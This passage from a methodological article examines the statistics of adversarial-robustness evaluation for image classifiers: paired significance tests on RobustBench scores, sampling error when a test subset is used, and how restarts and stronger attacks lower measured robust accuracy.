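In the same table, the first entry had a best-known robust accuracy of 73.71% and the second had 73.10%. That is 7,371 and 7,310 correct out of 10,000 images, a lead of 61. The 95% intervals, calculated separately for each network, run from 72.8% to 74.6% and from 72.2% to 74.0%. They overlap so much that each contains the other network's score.

The number of discordant images depends on how many images both networks withstood, which the table does not give. It is smallest if the first network withstood every image that the second did, which leaves just the 61. It is largest if no image defeated both. The 2,629 images that broke the first network and the 2,690 that broke the second are then all different, for a total of 5,319. Between these extremes, the same two scores give very different results:

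| Discordant images | Share | $z$ | 95% interval for the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 (the minimum) | 0.6% | 7.8 | 0.46 to 0.76 |
| 201 (illustration) | 2% | 4.3 | 0.33 to 0.89 |
| 801 (illustration) | 8% | 2.2 | 0.06 to 1.16 |
| 3,905 (unrelated networks) | 39% | 0.98 | −0.61 to 1.83 |
| 5,319 (the maximum) | 53% | 0.84 | −0.82 to 2.04 |

The lead is significant if $61/\sqrt{b+c}$ exceeds 1.96, which happens when at most 968 images, or 9.7% of the test set, are discordant. The published totals don't show whether this is the case, so an evaluator would have to run both networks and record the outcome for each image.

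Totals are enough to tell whether a lead is significant when it is very small or very large. For two networks that score near 73%, a lead of under 0.06 points is never significant in the exact test, while a lead of more than about 1.4 points is always significant, even with the maximum number of discordant images. For example, the fourth and seventh entries, at 71.07% and 68.94%, differ by 213 images and can have at most 5,999 discordant ones, so $z$ is at least 2.75. These thresholds apply to a pair chosen in advance, and a reader who searches a whole leaderboard for significant gaps needs stricter ones.

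The top two networks probably fail on many of the same images, because the second is the first with an extra operator, called MeanSparse, added after training. If 2% or even 8% of images were discordant, the first network's lead would be significant.

However, the two scores come from different attacks. Under AutoAttack alone the second network scores 75.28%, which would put it 1.57 points ahead. Its lower score of 73.10% comes from APGD combined with BPDA, which swaps a component that has unhelpful gradients for a smoother one while the attack computes its direction. The stronger attack lowered the second network's score by 218 images, more than three times the first network's lead. McNemar's test is calculated from the recorded outcomes, so it would show whether the lead is too large to be due to chance in the choice of images, but not whether the evaluators searched equally hard for adversarial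 examples against both networks.

### How much robust networks overlap

In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked 19 published networks separately on the CIFAR-10 test set, using APGD with an untargeted version of the difference of logits ratio loss. They then excluded two networks with almost no robustness. Under attack, all 17 remaining networks correctly classified 3,319 of the 10,000 images, and none correctly classified another 2,471. Only some of the networks correctly classified the other 4,210.

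These counts set limits on the average number of discordant images per pair of networks. Seventeen networks form 136 pairs. An image on which $k$ of the networks fail is discordant for $k(17-k)$ of the pairs, which is at least 16 (if $k$ is 1 or 16) and at most 72 (if $k$ is 8 or 9). With 4,210 divided images, the average pair therefore has between 495 and 2,229 discordant images, or about 5% to 22% of the test set. Unrelated networks with the same scores would be discordant on about 49%. For two networks with similar scores, pairing would thus reduce the standard error from 0.70 points to between 0.22 and 0.47.

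The overlap is high partly because some classes are harder than others. Images of planes, cars, horses, ships and trucks often survived on every network, while most images of birds, cats, deer and dogs did not.

The 9.7% limit for the top two CIFAR-10 entries falls inside the range of 5% to 22%, so we would not know whether the lead is significant even if the two entries overlapped as much as the average pair. The networks that Schwinn and colleagues tested are also older and weaker, with scores from 47% to 64% under this attack. They were trained with many methods, and a network and its modified copy are likely to overlap more.

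Ordinary classifiers tested on unaltered images overlap to a similar degree. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, which left a discordant share of 15%. If their errors had been independent, the expected figures would have been 62% and 38%.

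*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports only one of the two discordant cells, the images that the weaker classifier gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. These made up less than 9% of the images for every pair of ImageNet classifiers in the study, and less than 5% for 76% of the pairs. The total discordant share is twice this figure plus the lead. If a pair had 5% in that cell and a lead of half a point, 10.5% of its images would be discordant, and the 95% margin on the lead would be ±0.6 points with 10,000 images.

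Robust training does not necessarily make networks more alike. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that the predictions of robust networks agreed less, and that differences in accuracy did not explain the lower agreement. The study measured whether networks chose the same class, not whether they withstood attacks on the same images. Still, its result is a reason to count the discordant images for each pair of models rather than assume there are few.

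### The gain from pairing in language-model tests

Wang measured the benefit of pairing on a much larger scale, comparing more than 100,000 pairs of language models on many tests. For models with similar scores, the variance of the paired difference was usually about $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single model's score. An unpaired comparison has twice that variance, so pairing reduced the standard error by about 30%. Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one score.

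Under the rule, two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, need to differ by about 8 points instead of 11 for the difference to be significant. Exceptions included multiple-choice tests on which models did little better than guessing.

Two other papers recommend pairing but do not measure its benefit on real models. Miller illustrates the gain with an assumed correlation of 0.5 and states that pairing would cut the variance by a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half. Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose outcomes were mostly positively correlated. They note that a negative correlation could make a paired comparison less precise than an unpaired one. On small tests, the coverage of normal intervals was too low for paired differences, as it was for single scores.

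The robust networks in Schwinn and colleagues' study agreed with each other somewhat more often than Wang's rule would predict. For an average score of 56%, the rule gives a variance of about 0.25, while the average discordant share was at most 22%. The gap may arise because language models usually answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, which creates disagreements even between equally good models. A robust classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, although the attack on it may still involve chance.

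But less randomness does not always mean a smaller paired error. Wang compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at two settings, one of which makes their answers more random than the other. At the less random setting, more of the error came from the choice of questions and less from chance in the answers, but the total was about the same.

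## Scores measured on a subset of the test set

Attacking all 10,000 images is slow, so many evaluators test a network on 1,000 or fewer. Their scores have a larger sampling error, and how much that matters depends on whether the scores being compared come from the same images.

### The cost of a full test set

Croce and colleagues timed AutoAttack on a single graphics processor. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it took 11.8 hours for a network with a robust accuracy of 62.82%, and 15.1 hours for another network under the $\ell_2$ limit. Less robust networks take less time, because the first attacks break more of their images. Testing the first network on 1,000 images would take a little over an hour. On ImageNet, a small network took 1.6 hours for 5,000 images, so the full validation set of 50,000 would have taken about 16 hours.

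Some defences take far longer to test. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* presents one that adds noise to every image and then removes it with a generative model, which is meant to remove any adversarial perturbation too. This raises the time needed to classify one CIFAR-10 image from 0.055 seconds to 10.56 seconds. Classifying the whole test set one image at a time would take 29 hours instead of nine minutes, even without an attack. An attack that runs for 100 iterations and averages each gradient over 20 random repetitions has to run the defended classifier 2,000 times per image. The researchers therefore attacked only 512 images.

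Computing certificates is also slow. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, report that certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 12 seconds with the standard method and 26 with their own. At those speeds, 10,000 images would take about 33 and 72 hours per network, and they were comparing five methods at many settings. They ran their main CIFAR-10 comparison on 200 images.

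A faster attack can make a subset unnecessary. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) describes a single attack that came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on ten CIFAR-10 networks in 3% of the running time.

### Which images evaluators choose

The simplest subset is the first 1,000 images in the published file. Anyone who loads the file in order gets the same images, so a paper doesn't need to list image numbers. Papers on randomized smoothing, a way of certifying images by adding noise to them, often use every twentieth CIFAR-10 image, 500 in all.

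Other evaluators draw a random subset once and reuse it. The 512 images in the purification study are one such subset. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets, or 2,500 images from each. For RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images at random and published the list with code to load them, so researchers can test a network on the same images. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a large study of attacks carried over from one network to another, uses these 5,000 images for ImageNet and the entire test set for CIFAR-10.

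Two evaluations on the same images may still give a network slightly different inputs. Croce and colleagues noticed that using different versions of the same software libraries changed a network's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or eight of the 5,000 images. They suspected small differences in how the software resizes images, and kept the library versions constant for the leaderboard.

A third approach is to take the same number of images from each class. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) takes one validation image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and uses the same images for every network. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) takes five images per class and averages over ten runs. Averaging reduces the error due to chance in the attack and the defence, and it also reduces the error from the choice of images if each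 run draws new ones.

Some subsets contain 100 images or fewer. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026), on attacks that change a single pixel, lists CIFAR-10 subsets of 100, 500 and 1,000 images. *Keep It Real* (2025) used 64 images to attack a purification defence. The lowest accuracy was 21.9%, or 14 images classified correctly, with a 95% Wilson interval of 13.5% to 33.4%.

The defence had classified all of those 64 images correctly before the attack, so 21.9% is not a robust accuracy and would have to be multiplied by the clean accuracy to give one. The same selection makes networks harder to compare. The $\ell_1$ study computes attack success only over images that a network classifies correctly before the attack, so the success rates of two networks tested on the same 1,000 images may be based on different subsets. Robust accuracy computed over all 1,000 images doesn't have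 this problem.

### What 1,000 images can show

A set of 1,000 images is enough to measure large effects. When Melis and colleagues added APGD-T to APGD-CE on a set of this size, the two attacks together broke 36 more images than APGD-CE alone, a gain of 3.6 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points.

Their finding that FAB-T and Square Attack then left the score unchanged is less precise. When attacks succeed on none of 1,000 images, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the true share of images they would break still extends to 0.37%. The two attacks could therefore lower this network's score by up to about 0.4 points on a larger set, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring leaderboard entries.

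Differences between good attacks are often smaller still. The fast attack in the million-scale study lowered the scores of the ten CIFAR-10 networks by 0.03 to 0.16 points more than the best other single attack did. For seven of the ten, the difference was less than 0.1 points, or less than one image in 1,000. A test on the first 1,000 images would probably have shown a tie for most of these networks.

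Rankings of groups of models also come from sets of this size. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) evaluates ways of predicting robustness without a full attack, and most of its reference scores for image classifiers come from PGD on a fixed set of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For one group of 14 networks, it also uses RobustBench's AutoAttack scores, measured on the leaderboard's 5,000 images. If the two sets of scores rank the networks differently, the reason may be the attack, the perturbation limit or the choice of images.

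### The finite-population correction

For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, the binomial standard error is 1.55 points. This measures how far the score may lie from the network's robust accuracy on all photographs of the same kind. An evaluator may want to estimate only what the score would have been on the full test set. That estimate is a little more certain, because the subset is already part of that set.

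Let $\hat p$ be the score on $n$ images drawn at random from a test set of $N$, and $\hat q$ the score on the images left over. The full-set score $P$ is the weighted average of the two, so

$$\hat p - P = \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)(\hat p - \hat q)$$

If we treat the two parts as independent samples, the variance of $\hat p - \hat q$ is $p(1-p)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{N-n}\right)$. Multiplying by the square of the first factor gives $\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N}$. The exact result has $N-1$ in place of the last $N$, which makes no practical difference:

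$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\;\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

The second square root is the finite-population correction. It is close to 1 for a small subset and falls to 0 when the subset is the whole test set. For a score of 60%:

| Subset | SE for new images (points) | SE around the full-set score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of 10,000 | 3.46 | 3.43 |
| 500 of 10,000 | 2.19 | 2.14 |
| 512 of 10,000 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
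| 1,000 of 10,000 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 of 50,000 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

When a tenth of the test set is used, the finite-population correction reduces the standard error by only 5%, from 1.55 to 1.47 points. A score on the first 1,000 images can easily differ from the full-set score by two or three points, even if those images are as good as a random draw. The correction applies only to claims about the full test set, so the standard error for new photographs is still 1.55 points.

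### One draw shared by everyone

If two evaluators use the same fixed subset, a paired comparison works just as it does on the full set, only with fewer images. If one score comes from a subset and the other from the full set, the luck of the draw affects only one of them and does not cancel out. For two networks near 60%, the 95% margins around their full-set difference are:

| How the two scores were measured | 95% margin (points) |
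|---|---|
| Both on the same 1,000 images, 8% of them discordant | ±1.7 |
| One on 1,000 images, the other on all 10,000 | ±2.9 |
| Each on its own random draw of 1,000 | ±4.1 |

Readers can't tell from a description such as "1,000 test images" whether two papers used the same images. A subset with a published list of image numbers is therefore more useful than a somewhat larger one that nobody else can reproduce.

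The drawback of a shared subset is that its sampling error affects every paper that uses it in a similar way. Suppose the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 images are one point easier than average for most robust networks. Every paper that uses them would then report scores about one point too high. Agreement among ten such papers would not show that their scores are accurate, because they all used the same images.

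The luck of the draw can also be hard to separate from the effect of a weaker attack. The networks that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested on a quarter of the images scored about 0.5 points higher than on RobustBench. The researchers also left out FAB and used fewer attack steps, which can only raise a score. But a draw of 2,500 images has a standard error of about 0.8 points around the full-set score, and an easy draw would raise most of the scores together, as a weaker attack would. Running the same weakened attack on the other 7,500 images would show how much of the half point comes from the draw.

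### Class balance and the order of the file

Because some classes are harder to defend than others, a subset with too many deer, for example, would make most networks look worse.

*SORA* (2026) describes the full CIFAR-10 test set as having 1,000 images of each class. A random subset of 1,000 images contains 100 of each class on average, with a standard deviation of 9. Suppose that a network is robust on 75% of the images in five easy classes and on 45% in five hard ones. The number of easy images in the subset then has a standard deviation of 15, and replacing 15 hard images with easy ones raises the score by 0.45 points. Balancing the classes exactly would reduce the standard error for new images only from 1.55 to 1.47 points, because most of the variation is between images of the same class.

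A plain random draw from the ImageNet validation set can miss some classes entirely. The set has 50 images per class, so if 5,000 images are drawn, or one in ten, each class has about a 0.5% chance of not appearing, and about five of the 1,000 classes are expected to be missing. This has little effect on the overall score, but the sample is too small to support any statement about single classes, most of which have between three and seven images.

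The first 1,000 images may or may not resemble a random draw, depending on how the file is sorted. If the CIFAR-10 test file were sorted by class, they would all be planes. The published order is mixed, and the AutoAttack log for the network Robust Principles gives a rough check on it. AutoAttack processes images in the order it receives them, which is normally the file order. The first four batches in the log contain 1,024 correctly classified images, which come from roughly the first 1,100 in the test set. APGD-CE broke 219 of them (21.4%), compared with 20.8% over all the full batches. The difference is about half a standard error, so for this network, at least, the start of the file was not noticeably easier or harder than the rest.

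Choosing a subset of ImageNet takes more care because many copies of the validation set keep each class in its own folder. Software that reads the folders in turn returns the images sorted by class, so the first 1,000 images would come from only 20 of the 1,000 classes.

### A check with 512 images

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* tests its own 512-image subset. The researchers ran AutoAttack on 25 published networks using those images and compared the results with the scores that RobustBench reports on its much larger sets. They report a gap of under 1.5 points for most networks, and conclude that the networks' relative performance stayed the same and that the subset is adequate.

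The first statement is correct but only weakly supports the conclusion. The gap is under 1.5 points for 16 of the 25 networks, and the largest gap is 3.01 points. With a standard error of about two points, a random draw of 512 images would produce a gap under 1.5 points slightly more than half the time. The observed gaps are about what the formula predicts for a subset of this size, so the subset is fair, but scores measured on it are imprecise.

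One ImageNet network scored 31.06% on the 512 images and 29.22% on RobustBench's 5,000. It had scored 27.6% in an earlier AutoAttack evaluation on 1,000 validation images. The choice of images is enough to explain this 3.5-point spread.

The order of the networks did not stay entirely the same either. Among networks of the same architecture, three pairs changed places:

| Limit | Lead of the first network on the full set | Lead on 512 images |
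|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 60.75% to 60.04% (+0.71) | 61.72% to 62.11% (−0.39) |
| $\ell_2$ | 66.44% to 66.09% (+0.35) | 66.41% to 67.77% (−1.36) |
| $\ell_2$ | 80.53% to 80.42% (+0.11) | 79.88% to 80.86% (−0.98) |

The comparison also shows that a subset can shift the scores of many networks in the same direction. Of the 11 CIFAR-10 networks tested under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, ten scored higher on the subset than on the full set, and the average gain over all 11 was 1.2 points. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, seven of ten scored lower on the subset, and the average gap was almost zero. No single correction would therefore fit both limits.

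In a paired comparison, the common 1.2 points cancel out, but the rest of each network's gap does not. The 11 gaps have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the difference between two networks has a standard error of about 1.5 points. By the formula for paired comparisons, this corresponds to a discordant share of about 12%. That is in the middle of the 5% to 22% range calculated from the counts by Schwinn and colleagues, although their counts are for different networks and attacks.

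The study's main comparison on CIFAR-10 uses the subset correctly, because it scores both networks on the same 512 images. The purification defence scored 70.64% with one architecture, and the best earlier network trained without extra data scored 65.24%, a lead of 5.4 points. The earlier network's score on RobustBench is 63.44%, and using that score instead would have increased the lead to 7.2 points.

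The largest gain they report, 7.68 points on ImageNet, compares 43.18% on the subset with 35.50% copied from another paper. A score near 43% on 512 images has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the gain is too large to be due only to which images were drawn. But all four ImageNet networks with both kinds of score scored higher on the subset, by 1.6 points on average, so the gain is probably somewhat smaller than stated.

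### A check with 200, 500 and 10,000 images

Lyu and colleagues took up the question because their results for the standard smoothing method, introduced by Cohen and colleagues in 2019, were lower than the published ones. They had tested on 200 images, and found that the released code for the 2019 method used 500, although the paper describes a test on the full set. They trained networks with three approaches at four noise levels and measured the accuracy of each on 200, 500 and all 10,000 images. These accuracies were measured without any attack, but sampling works the same way for robust accuracy.

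| Noise level $\sigma$ | Method | 200 images | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Standard, retuned | 79.0 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| 0.12 | Adaptive | 78.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| 0.25 | Standard, retuned | 70.6 | 75.6 | 77.2 |
| 0.25 | Adaptive | 72.6 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| 0.5 | Standard, retuned | 63.6 | 65.2 | 66.1 |
| 0.5 | Adaptive | 64.0 | 65.9 | 67.9 |
| 1.0 | Standard, retuned | 48.0 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
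| 1.0 | Adaptive | 49.3 | 50.5 | 51.5 |

Lyu and colleagues estimate that using 200 images shifted their scores by about 2 points, the average difference from the scores on 500 images. But compared with the full test set, scores on the 200 images were 3.4 points lower on average and 6.6 points lower in the worst case, over all 12 combinations, including the standard method with its original settings. Scores on the 500 images were also lower than on the full test set, by 1.2 points on average.

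All 12 results fall short, but they come from one draw of images, so their agreement is not strong evidence of a fault in the subset. A random set of 200 images has a standard error of roughly three points at these accuracies. The average shortfall of 3.4 points is only a little larger, so chance is enough to explain it.

The adaptive method's lead over the retuned standard method changed by at most 1.5 points between the 200-image subset and the full set, while the scores themselves changed by up to 6.6. But 200 images were still too few to rank the two methods. At the lowest noise level, the adaptive method was half a point behind on the subset and 0.7 points ahead on the full set. At the next level, it led by 2.0 points on the subset and 0.5 on the full set.

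### Certified accuracy: sampling within each image

A certified accuracy from randomized smoothing involves a second kind of sampling. The method classifies an image by vote: a network labels many copies of it, each with different random noise, and the most frequent label wins. The certificate depends on how clear the vote is. Let $\underline{p}$ be a lower confidence bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. If a single rival class could have all the other votes, no $\ell_2$ perturbation smaller than

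$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Nobody can compute the exact share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, so the evaluator estimates it. Lyu and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to find the winning label and 50,000 more to bound its share, with a 5% chance of error. For a radius of 1 at $\sigma = 0.5$, the bound must reach $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%. With 50,000 copies, the bound is about 0.1 percentage points below the measured share, so the only qualifying images that fail certification are those whose true share is just above 97.7%. With 1,000 copies, the gap would be 0.8 points, and more qualifying images would fail.

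The number of copies also limits the largest radius that can be certified. If all 50,000 copies receive the same label, the bound is $0.05^{1/50{,}000}$, or 99.994%, and the radius is 3.85 $\sigma$. With 1,000 copies, the radius can't exceed 2.75 $\sigma$, however robust the network is. Two certified accuracies are therefore comparable only if they were measured on the same images with similar numbers of copies.

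Errors in the other direction are also possible. A 5% chance of error per image allows an average of up to ten false certificates per 200 images. The real number should be far smaller, because an error matters only if the image's true radius is just short of the one tested.

For a random subset, the binomial formula already accounts for this second layer of randomness, because each image still yields one yes-or-no outcome with variance $p(1-p)$, whether the randomness comes from the choice of image, the noise or both. The finite-population correction, however, applies only to the choice of images. Running the certification on all 10,000 images removes that part of the error, but a second run with new noise could still certify a slightly different set.

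## How restarts and stronger attacks lower a score

An incomplete search for adversarial examples can only make a score too high. Testing more images doesn't correct this error, although it does reduce sampling error, which can push the score up or down.

### Why the error has one direction

Repeating an attack or adding a different one can lower the number of images counted as robust but can't raise it, because an image counts as broken once any attempt succeeds.

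*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2023) proves this for attack ensembles, which are sets of attacks run on the same images, such as AutoAttack. It also proves that an attack adds at most as much to a large ensemble as to a smaller one contained in it, because the large ensemble has already broken some of the same images.

The rule holds only if images broken by earlier attacks still count as broken. An evaluator who replaces one attack with another may get a higher score, because the new attack can miss images that the old one broke. Liu and colleagues' ensemble left one CIFAR-10 network at 62.79%, although an earlier evaluation had brought it down to 62.76%. RobustBench avoids this problem by sorting on best-known robust accuracy. Combining the evaluations image by image would give a bound at least as tight, since two attacks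 with similar totals may break different images.

Classifiers that use random numbers while classifying are an exception. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) presents one that can also decline to answer. Given enough tries, it would probably reject even an unaltered image at least once. If a randomized classifier fails on a certain clean image 1% of the time, twenty tries have an 18% chance of producing at least one failure without any perturbation, and the measured robust accuracy could be too low. The researchers avoided this problem by using a fixed set of noise vectors for each attack. RobustBench excludes randomized classifiers, so its scores are not affected.

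### A probability of success for each image

An attack that starts from a random point may fail on an image at the first attempt and succeed at the second. Let $q_i$ be the probability that one attempt breaks image $i$. The image survives one attempt with probability $1-q_i$ and $r$ independent attempts with probability $(1-q_i)^r$. The expected score after $r$ attempts is the average of these probabilities:

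$$E[\hat R_r] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)^r$$

Images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack have $q_i = 1$.

Take a network and 10,000 test images. The attack can never break 6,000 of the images and always breaks 3,900. On each of the remaining 100, it succeeds in one attempt out of five, so $q_i = 0.2$. One attempt leaves an average of 80 of these 100 images standing, for a score of 60.80%. Further attempts bring the score closer to 60.00%:

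| Attempts per image | Expected survivors among the 100 | Expected score | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 60.80% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 64.0 | 60.64% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 60.33% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 60.01% | 0.01 |

The last column comes from the binomial formula. With one attempt, the number of survivors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times0.2\times0.8} = 4$ images, or 0.04 points. Nearly all single-attempt runs would score between 60.7% and 60.9%, which is about 0.8 points too high. This error is 20 times the standard deviation, so close agreement between random seeds does not show that a score is right.

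Averaging ten single-attempt runs does not help either, because the average would still be close to 60.80%. If the evaluator instead counted an image as broken when any of the ten runs broke it, the expected score would be 60.11% for the same amount of computation.

Comparing the lists of images that two runs broke can show that the search was incomplete, even when the totals are close. In the example, the totals of two single-attempt runs would typically differ by about six images, but on average each run would break 16 images that the other missed.

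An evaluator can learn little even from the lists if the probabilities are very small. If $q_i$ is 0.001 for each of the 100 uncertain images, the expected score is 61.00% after one attempt and 60.98% after 20, so the evaluator might conclude that restarts make no difference. After 1,000 attempts, the expected score would be 60.37%.

As the number of restarts grows, the score approaches the share of images that this attack can never break. That share is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a different attack might break some of those images.

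### Measured effects of restarts

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports a test of one robust network with up to 20 restarts of a PGD attack. The score was only about 0.2 points lower with 20 restarts than with five. Croce and Hein later measured 59.53% with AutoAttack, about three points below the paper's robust accuracy of 62.5%. The paper's figure was therefore too high, even though the small effect of extra restarts suggested that the search was nearly complete.

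Restarts had a larger effect on a network from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). Its robust accuracy was 57.4% under the paper's usual attack and 57.2% under a longer one with 100 steps and no restarts. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. He used only 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points around the full-set score. The choice of images may explain part of the 4.3-point drop, but probably not all of it. Under AutoAttack, the network scores 54.92% on the full test set.

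Switching to a different attack can lower a score more than restarting the same one many times. Croce and Hein compared five restarts of an untargeted attack with nine attempts that each aimed at a different wrong class. Both versions used the difference of logits ratio loss. The targeted version gave the lower score in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For one CIFAR-10 network, the score was 55.46% with the untargeted version and 52.85% with the targeted one. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually gave the lower score.

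*PDPGD* (2021) introduces another gradient-based attack. With 10 restarts, it outperformed 100 restarts of FAB, the third attack in AutoAttack's sequence, on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network tested.

Many restarts of a good attack can still match a more varied search. Before AutoAttack existed, a network trained by local linearization had a reported robust accuracy of 52.81% under a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or up to 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack later gave 52.84%, or three more surviving images, with at most 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries per image.

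The choice of attack can also affect a score far more than randomness in training does. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a fast training method had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack. That is a drop of about nine points, while the AutoAttack score had a spread of only ±0.58 points over three seeds. A small spread over seeds therefore doesn't show how far a stronger attack would lower a PGD score.

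### AutoAttack scores and best-known scores

The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 shows how much later evaluations have lowered AutoAttack scores. In April 2026, the best-known robust accuracy was below the AutoAttack score for 16 of the 99 entries:

| Entry | AutoAttack | Best-known | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 networks also tested with MultiTargeted | 56.86% to 66.58% | 56.82% to 66.56% | −0.01 to −0.13 |
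| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | −0.37 |
| MeanSparse, first network | 75.28% | 73.10% | −2.18 |
| MeanSparse, second network | 72.08% | 68.94% | −3.14 |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | −7.08 |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | −11.10 |

MultiTargeted is a gradient attack that aims at different wrong classes in turn. The 11 networks tested with it have conventional designs, and adding the attack made each one misclassify 1 to 13 more images. The large corrections to scores are for networks with unusual components that make the standard search less effective.

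The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values within each layer, so its output can jump when the input changes slightly, which makes gradients a poor guide for an attacker. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, caused most of the later part of that drop. Croce and Hein then gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, and measured 8.0% on 500 images. With 30 restarts, Croce and colleagues got 7.40%.

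The $q_i$ model shows why repeated AutoAttack runs might not have revealed the problem. Suppose that about 1,300 uncertain images each had a 10% chance of breaking per attempt. The score would drop by 11.1 points between one attempt and 30, but scores from single-attempt runs would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points.

Because of this case, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. If a search without gradients finds many adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed, the gradients are probably misleading. The warning cannot detect images that all four attacks miss.

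For the other 83 entries, the best-known score equals the AutoAttack score. In many cases, this may only mean that nobody has submitted a lower result to RobustBench. The locally linearized network, for example, is still listed at 52.84%, although its developers reported 52.81%.

### Attack ensembles built automatically

Liu and colleagues tested how much they could improve on AutoAttack against ordinary robust networks. Their program starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most additional images per iteration. They ran it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using one fairly weak robust network for the $\ell_\infty$ limit and another for $\ell_2$. The resulting $\ell_\infty$ ensemble has four attacks with 633 iterations in total and no repeated attempts.

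They applied the two ensembles, without further tuning, to 45 networks from RobustBench. For 29 of them, the new score was lower than any previously known. These are the reductions relative to AutoAttack:

| Test set and limit | Networks | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 20 | 0.01 to 0.46, median 0.055 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 15 | 0 for 11 networks, 0.01 to 3.28 for the others |
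| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 0.18 to 1.44 |

For most of the CIFAR networks, the new ensembles broke fewer than ten images that AutoAttack had missed. On ImageNet, the number was larger, between 9 and 72 of the 5,000 images.

Liu and colleagues also report that an ensemble they built specifically against the top CIFAR-10 network in their study lowered its score from 66.53% to 46.3%. This result is harder to interpret. A 20-point drop would be remarkable because the program chose from the same pool of attacks as before, and RobustBench still listed the network at 66.56% in April 2026. With a saved set of the adversarial images, anyone could check the result by running the network on them.

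### When the error cancels between two models

Let $m$ be the share of test images that an allowed perturbation can break but the attack did not. A measured score is then the true robust accuracy plus $m$, and the measured lead of network A over network B is

$$\hat R_A - \hat R_B = (R_A - R_B) + (m_A - m_B)$$

The error cancels if the attack misses the same number of breakable images on both networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* relies on this when it argues that its weakened version of AutoAttack does not affect comparisons between models, because every model faced the same settings. But identical settings do not guarantee equal values of $m$.

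For similar networks, the assumption is often reasonable. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 networks that Liu and colleagues tested under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, 17 lost between 0.01 and 0.09 points under the stronger search, so the gap between any two of them changed by at most 0.08 points. The other three lost 0.15, 0.17 and 0.46 points.

Other studies have found that restarts leave the order of models unchanged, but the differences they measured were large. *Self-Progressing Robust Training* (2020) compares three training methods under attacks with one to ten random starts. The method it proposes always scored at least 61%, while the other two fell as low as 56.7% and 45.21%. A small change in each score could not have reversed leads of four points or more. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image raised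 the attack's success rate on all the networks tested, and those with differential attention, a modified transformer component, remained at least as vulnerable as their standard counterparts.

A small lead can reverse if the two networks respond differently to restarts. Compare the network in the earlier example, A, with a network B that has no uncertain images. The attack always breaks 3,980 images on B and never breaks the other 6,020:

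| Attempts per image | Network A | Network B | Lead of A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.80% | 60.20% | +0.60 |
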